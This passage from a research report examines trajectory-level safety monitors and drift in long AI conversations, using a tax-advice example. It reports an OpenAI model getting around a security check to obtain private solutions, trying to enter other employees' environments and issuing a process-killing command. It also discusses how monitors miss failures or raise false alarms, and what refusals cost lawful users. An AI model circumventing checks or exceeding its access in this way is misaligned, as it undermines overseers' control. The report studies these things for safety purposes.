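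On these questions, THRD raised the refusal rate by 2.8 percentage points for both models. If each turn of a lawful conversation independently carried an extra 2.8 percent risk of refusal, the taxpayer would be locked out in about 20 percent of eight-turn conversations. The rate for tax conversations is probably lower, because the test questions were written to sound dangerous.

TRACE's figures for harmless questions also come from single prompts. Among these three methods, only TrajSafe has results for refusals over whole benign conversations.

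TrajSafe can also stop intervening when the user returns to legitimate requests. In one example, a parent alternated between asking how to monitor a child's phone secretly and asking about open, legitimate parental controls. TrajSafe intervened on the two requests about secret monitoring and let the agent answer the other three, whereas a permanent refusal would have blocked all five. The example is weak evidence about TrajSafe's memory, though, because the two requests it intervened on were explicit enough for a turn-level monitor to catch.

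### Warning before an agent finishes

Li and colleagues built an auditor called TRACES, which works differently from the similarly named TRACE. It is a separate monitor that only raises alarms. Like SafeDream, it uses the internal activity of a fixed language model. It estimates the probability that an agent's whole run will turn out unsafe and updates that estimate as the run continues.

TRACES is relevant to the designer because the benchmarks evaluate what the agent did. In one run, the user asked for nothing harmful, but the agent moved from looking up business contacts to using sensitive account details, and then started a payment without asking for confirmation. TRACES raised its risk estimate sharply at the sixth step, before the payment.

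Across four benchmarks and two versions of the auditor, TRACES flagged between 32 and 62 percent of unsafe runs before the last step. This is useful early warning, but it has two important limits:

- An alarm counts as early if it comes before the run ends, even if the agent has already done the damage, so the published rates don't tell us the detection lead.
- Early alarms were often wrong. For one version on ATBench, 76 percent of them were correct, in a test where half the runs were unsafe. The published figures imply false early alarms in about 13 percent of safe runs, which would produce overwhelmingly false alarms if drift in tax advice is rare.

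The early-warning rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A prompted GPT-5.2 flagged 55 percent of unsafe ATBench runs early, more than either version of TRACES, but it also flagged most of the safe runs.

TRACES learns from one label per complete run, so a tax expert could mark a whole conversation as lawful or unlawful without identifying where it became unlawful. This would make training data cheaper. The developer would still need those points labeled in the test set to check whether the alarms came in time. Li and colleagues tested TRACES only on recorded runs, so they don't know whether acting on its alarms would have prevented any harm.

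### Choosing a response

A monitor that detects the problem at turn 6 still has to respond, and the best response changes during the designer's conversation.

| Response | Possible use in the designer's case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the facts | At turn 6, ask whether she uses any part of the room only for work | TrajSafe could choose this, but there is no separate result for it |
| Correct the advice | At turn 7, remove the room from the total and tell her why | No direct test of retracting earlier advice |
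| Warn | At turn 5, say that the husband's pay must match his work | TrajSafe could add a caution, but there is no separate result for it |
| Pause | At turn 7, hold the return until someone has checked the figures | No test in these studies, though a monitor at OpenAI can pause an agent |
| Send to a human | At turn 5, have a tax professional judge what pay is reasonable | TrajSafe could suggest a specialist, but no specialist took part |
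| Refuse | At turn 8, decline to backdate the log and offer an honest one with today's date | TrajSafe, TRACE and THRD all used refusals |

The purchasing agents that Okamoto and colleagues tested often corrected themselves when asked to double-check. This is the best evidence on correction, though it is indirect. A tax monitor could make the same request and include the relevant fact.

Guo and colleagues found some evidence that what a monitor tells the agent matters. They compared TrajSafe, which gives the agent specific instructions, with existing guard models that also received the full history but whose alarms triggered a standard warning. One guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, raised alarms in 76 percent of turns in harmful conversations with Llama, but Llama still gave harmful help in 29.6 percent of conversations. With TrajSafe, which intervened in 40 percent of turns, the rate was 9.9 percent.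 TrajSafe's specific instructions may have worked better than a standard warning, or it may have picked better moments to intervene, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

In harmful conversations, TrajSafe diverted or probed more often than it refused outright, but this doesn't prove that a question works better than a refusal. Researchers could test this by copying a tax conversation just before it crosses into evasion and trying a different response in each copy. TrajSafe's training already branches conversations in a similar way. The researchers would record whether the return was correct and whether the user finished it, then repeat the test on lawful conversations where the monitor had raised a false alarm.

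## What has been observed in deployed systems

Deployed models sometimes behave well early in a conversation and badly later, but nobody has published a good estimate of how often this happens. The recorded cases come from software work, mental health and small talk. Many people now ask AI systems about their taxes, but we know very little about how those conversations develop.

### A monitor that can pause the agent

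OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor, used inside the company, that reviews whole trajectories. OpenAI had begun limited internal use of a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it.

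On one task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to obtain them. A security check blocked its first attempt, but it then got around the check. OpenAI presents this as an example of how each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. Turns 5 to 7 of the designer's conversation have the same structure, since a job description, a total and a completed form are each ordinary things to produce but together make a false return.

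But OpenAI's case was easier to detect in one respect. Unlike the designer's agent, OpenAI's model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the check.

A second failure is closer to hers. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's public rules, which told participants to post on GitHub. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Similar training might help a tax agent remember the exclusive-use rule when it adds up the deductions, leaving the monitor fewer errors to catch.

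After these incidents, OpenAI suspended access and built the monitor. It reviews the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

Letting the user resume the agent makes sense when the user is the person it might harm, but with tax evasion the user may gain from the violation. If the monitor paused the agent at turn 7 and pointed out the guest bed, an honest designer would correct the figure, but someone who wanted the deduction would continue. A tax monitor might therefore need a second person to approve a return that is unlawful on the stated facts. It would also need tax law among its boundaries, because the designer never sets a limit that the agent could break.

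To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of internal settings where it had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but the company published no rates. The model didn't always attempt the same actions in the reruns, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction of the original settings. Every setting came from a failure OpenAI already knew about, so the test doesn't measure how the monitor handles new kinds of failure.

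OpenAI rated all the missed actions low severity. In one, the model tried without a good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. These ratings seem to depend partly on luck. By the same reasoning, an attempt to file a false tax return would be low severity if it failed only because the filing website was down.

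False alarms are just as hard to assess, because OpenAI gives no false-positive rate. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has been tuning the system to interrupt less, which implies that unnecessary interruptions were a problem. In July 2026 the company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. That is mildly reassuring, but it covers only circumvention that OpenAI noticed.

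### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged something close to drift in ChatGPT. The company wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT recommends a hotline when a user first talks about suicide, but much later in the same conversation it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

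The designer's agent does the same when it gives the right rule at turn 2 and contradicts it at turn 6. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, so the statement is good evidence that the problem exists. It doesn't cover how common the problem is or how many messages it takes to appear, and it is about self-harm, not tax. Developers have concentrated their training on suicide, so an agent could remain reliable on that subject through a long conversation and still drift into helping a user claim false deductions.

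OpenAI has since reported that an updated model was over 95 percent reliable even in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The company later announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that it had trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs from different points in a conversation. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others.

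These figures are hard to reconcile. The share of safe responses can't have started above 67 percent if it rose by half, or above 50 percent if it rose by 50 percentage points, so the earlier version failed at least a third of these tests. The most likely explanation is that the later tests were harder, since OpenAI describes them as challenging cases in which the risk became clear only over time. A reliability figure for long conversations is therefore of little use unless we know what the conversations contained.

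The same update also lets ChatGPT carry information from one conversation to another. A separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Such notes are a practical way to handle facts that matter in combination. For example, if the designer mentioned the guest bed in January and asked for her total deduction in a new conversation in April, the monitor would need only a note about the bed.

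Such a note would have to be accurate. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factuality. A slightly wrong note may be harmless if it makes ChatGPT more careful with someone in distress, but a tax note that left out the date she removed the bed could lead to the opposite of the correct answer. For now, OpenAI limits the method to self-harm and harm to others. It names biology and cybersecurity as possible next areas, but not tax.

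### Real conversations that went wrong late

Researchers outside the companies can study real conversations through WildChat, the public collection in which Mishra and colleagues looked for escalation. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, used it to find 229 conversations in which ChatGPT broke a rule of social conduct in a later reply but not in its first. These rules forbid chatbots, for example, from flattering users, pretending to be human or using tricks to prolong the conversation.

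So late failures do occur with real users. It is tempting to turn the 229 into a rate, but the way the researchers selected the conversations rules this out:

| Stage | Conversations left | The final 229 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Two to five turns with a clean opening | 55,207 | 0.4% |
| A later message counts as small talk | 5,314 | 4.3% |
| First model judge flags a violation | 1,789 | 12.8% |
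| Second model judge agrees | 348 | 65.8% |
| Third model judge agrees | 236 | 97.0% |

None of these shares measures how often late failures occur. The small-talk filter removed about 90 percent of the conversations, and no one checked the later replies in those conversations for violations. Going by the first judge alone, the rate among the rest would be 34 percent, eight times the rate after all the checks. Strict filtering suited Huang and colleagues' goal of collecting clear examples for a benchmark.

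A failure late in a conversation isn't always drift. The user's second message may have been the first to give the chatbot something to flatter. If someone asks about the weather and then shares a poem, excessive praise for the poem doesn't mean that the chatbot's standard has changed. Sending the poem in a new conversation would help show whether the earlier messages made a difference.

A smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to measuring change. They took 90 opening messages with replies from three models and had another model play the user for three more exchanges. They tracked whether the replies kept each rule that the opening message was known to put at risk. When the first reply kept a rule, a later reply broke it in 45.9 percent of cases. The rate per turn rose from 25.6 percent at turn 2 to 31.5 percent at turn 4.

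Much of the 25.6 percent probably has nothing to do with drift. The researchers selected cases where the first reply happened to be clean, so some violations would appear on a second try by chance alone. The further rise of about six points is better evidence of drift, because the selection can't explain it so easily, but it is small. Where the first reply had already broken the rule, the violation rate stayed near 68 percent at every later turn, so those models performed poorly from the start and didn't get worse.

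The researchers also had 16 models write their own replies at each point in the 229 conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 30.8 percent of the rules tested on opening messages and 64.7 percent in the longer conversations. Some increase was likely, because a single bad reply anywhere in a conversation counted as a violation. But GPT-4o's rate fell slightly, from 39.9 to 37.5 percent, so the counting method doesn't fully explain the results. A developer who chose between these two models based on their opening replies would have picked the one that did worse in longer conversations.

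This may apply only partly to tax, because more than two thirds of the rules tested in the longer conversations concerned flattery, artificially human speech or attempts to prolong the chat. The most relevant rule, which forbids going along with a user's questionable claims, made up only about 6 percent.

### Chatbots that give legal advice

The largest study on law, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), tested deployed models with invented users. It was based on 65 court cases about people who had given legal help without being lawyers. The cases involved immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law, and none was about tax. For each case, the researchers wrote a first-person account of the problem and three requests. In a foreclosure case, the user asks which documents to file, then asks for help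 writing them, then asks for legal authorities to cite.

They put these conversations to 23 models, with and without the user's location, and ran each version three times. Of the 26,910 responses, 58.4 percent contained legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5 percent for DeepSeek R1.

Newer models gave legal advice more often, and the trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0038), but its cause is less clear. It may partly reflect a change in the kind of model tested, because the six proprietary models all date from October 2025 or later, while the older models are all open and many are small. The researchers also point to company policy. Until January 2026, Anthropic's guidelines discouraged its models from giving specific legal advice. Claude Fable 5, released after that restriction was removed, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than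 the earlier Claude Haiku 4.5. But Fable 5 was also Anthropic's top paid model and Haiku its free one, so the policy change may not explain the whole difference.

The rule that Escher and colleagues applied allows people who aren't lawyers to give general legal information, but not to apply the law to someone's own situation. Advice can therefore break the rule without being harmful. The agent's best answer to the designer, at turn 2, would be a violation because it correctly explains how the exclusive-use rule affects her workroom, which has a guest bed in it. An agent that recited the rule without applying it to her room would pass. A tax monitor trained on these labels would flag most of the help that makes an agent useful.

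The audit provides only weak evidence of change within a conversation. Recommendations to consult a lawyer or legal aid group became less common after the first turn in 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 percentage points, but did not change significantly between the second and third turns. A gradual loss of caution should have continued. A simpler possible explanation is that the first message describes the whole situation, which makes it the natural point to suggest a lawyer, while the second often asks for a draft. A model that has already suggested a lawyer may not repeat the suggestion.

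Still, a missing referral can matter. If the assistant had advised the designer to see a tax professional only at turn 1, before she mentioned how little her husband does, she would not have learned from that advice why she needed one at turn 5.

Four lawyers also reviewed ten conversations each. They complained that the chatbots didn't ask for essential facts and accepted the user's view of the problem. For instance, when users asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots suggested ways to do it without asking whether the user could afford to keep the house. The sample is small, and lawyers have a professional interest in the question, but the criticism is specific and applies to turn 6, where the agent counted the room without asking about it.

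### People asking AI about their taxes

Adobe's *The new tax assistant* (2026) reports a poll in which 26 percent of respondents said they would use AI to file their latest tax return, compared with 11 percent a year earlier. Among people with freelance or business income, the share was 31 percent. Adobe, which sells an AI assistant for documents, surveyed 1,010 full-time workers about their own habits.

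Other polls find lower use. MyChesCo's *Survey Finds AI Use in Taxes Rising but Privacy Concerns Persist* describes a poll by the software company Qlik, in which only 11 percent of those required to file had used AI for tax help or planned to. Qlik's respondents included people aged 55 and over, of whom 2 percent had used it or planned to, which probably explains part of the difference. But use seems to be growing quickly. GovTech (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT received four times as many tax-related queries in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, though some of that increase may reflect ChatGPT's overall growth.

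Among those in Adobe's poll who expected to use AI, 83 percent planned to ask it questions they would be too embarrassed to ask a human adviser. Users may therefore tell an AI tax agent things they would never tell an accountant, including facts that rule out a deduction. Many honest people will also ask it nervous questions, which could easily be misclassified as drift by a monitor that keeps a running score.

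The reported failures are mostly plain mistakes. PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* describes a newspaper test in which four chatbots miscalculated the refund or tax due by more than $2,000 on average. In CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*, a former Treasury official warns that an IRS form headed "No tax on overtime" could lead a model to wrongly treat all overtime pay as untaxed. A monitor that relied on the same heading would approve the error.

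A client of Joshua Youngblood, who helps people with IRS problems, got into trouble because a chatbot said that cryptocurrency income under $3,000 didn't have to be reported. Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* and PYMNTS both take the story from Bloomberg. The story describes a single wrong answer, with no suggestion that the chatbot had stated the rule correctly earlier or that the client had pushed it toward a different one. A turn-level monitor that checked answers against the reporting rules could have caught the error, but a monitor that checked only for change during the conversation might not have flagged it.

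None of these accounts describes a real tax conversation that began with lawful advice and ended in evasion. This is weak evidence that such conversations don't happen, because they would rarely come to light. A user who got a bigger refund has no reason to complain, and one who faces an audit may not realize that the advice changed during the conversation.

Researchers could look for drift in collections of real chats, but they would need many tax conversations. If 1 in 1,000 drifted into unlawful advice, an expert would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At the escalation rate Mishra and colleagues found in WildChat, the expert would have to read about 10,000. WildChat's users agreed to let researchers collect their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT, and people who intend to hide income would probably refuse. The designer might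 well have accepted, since she didn't know anything was wrong.
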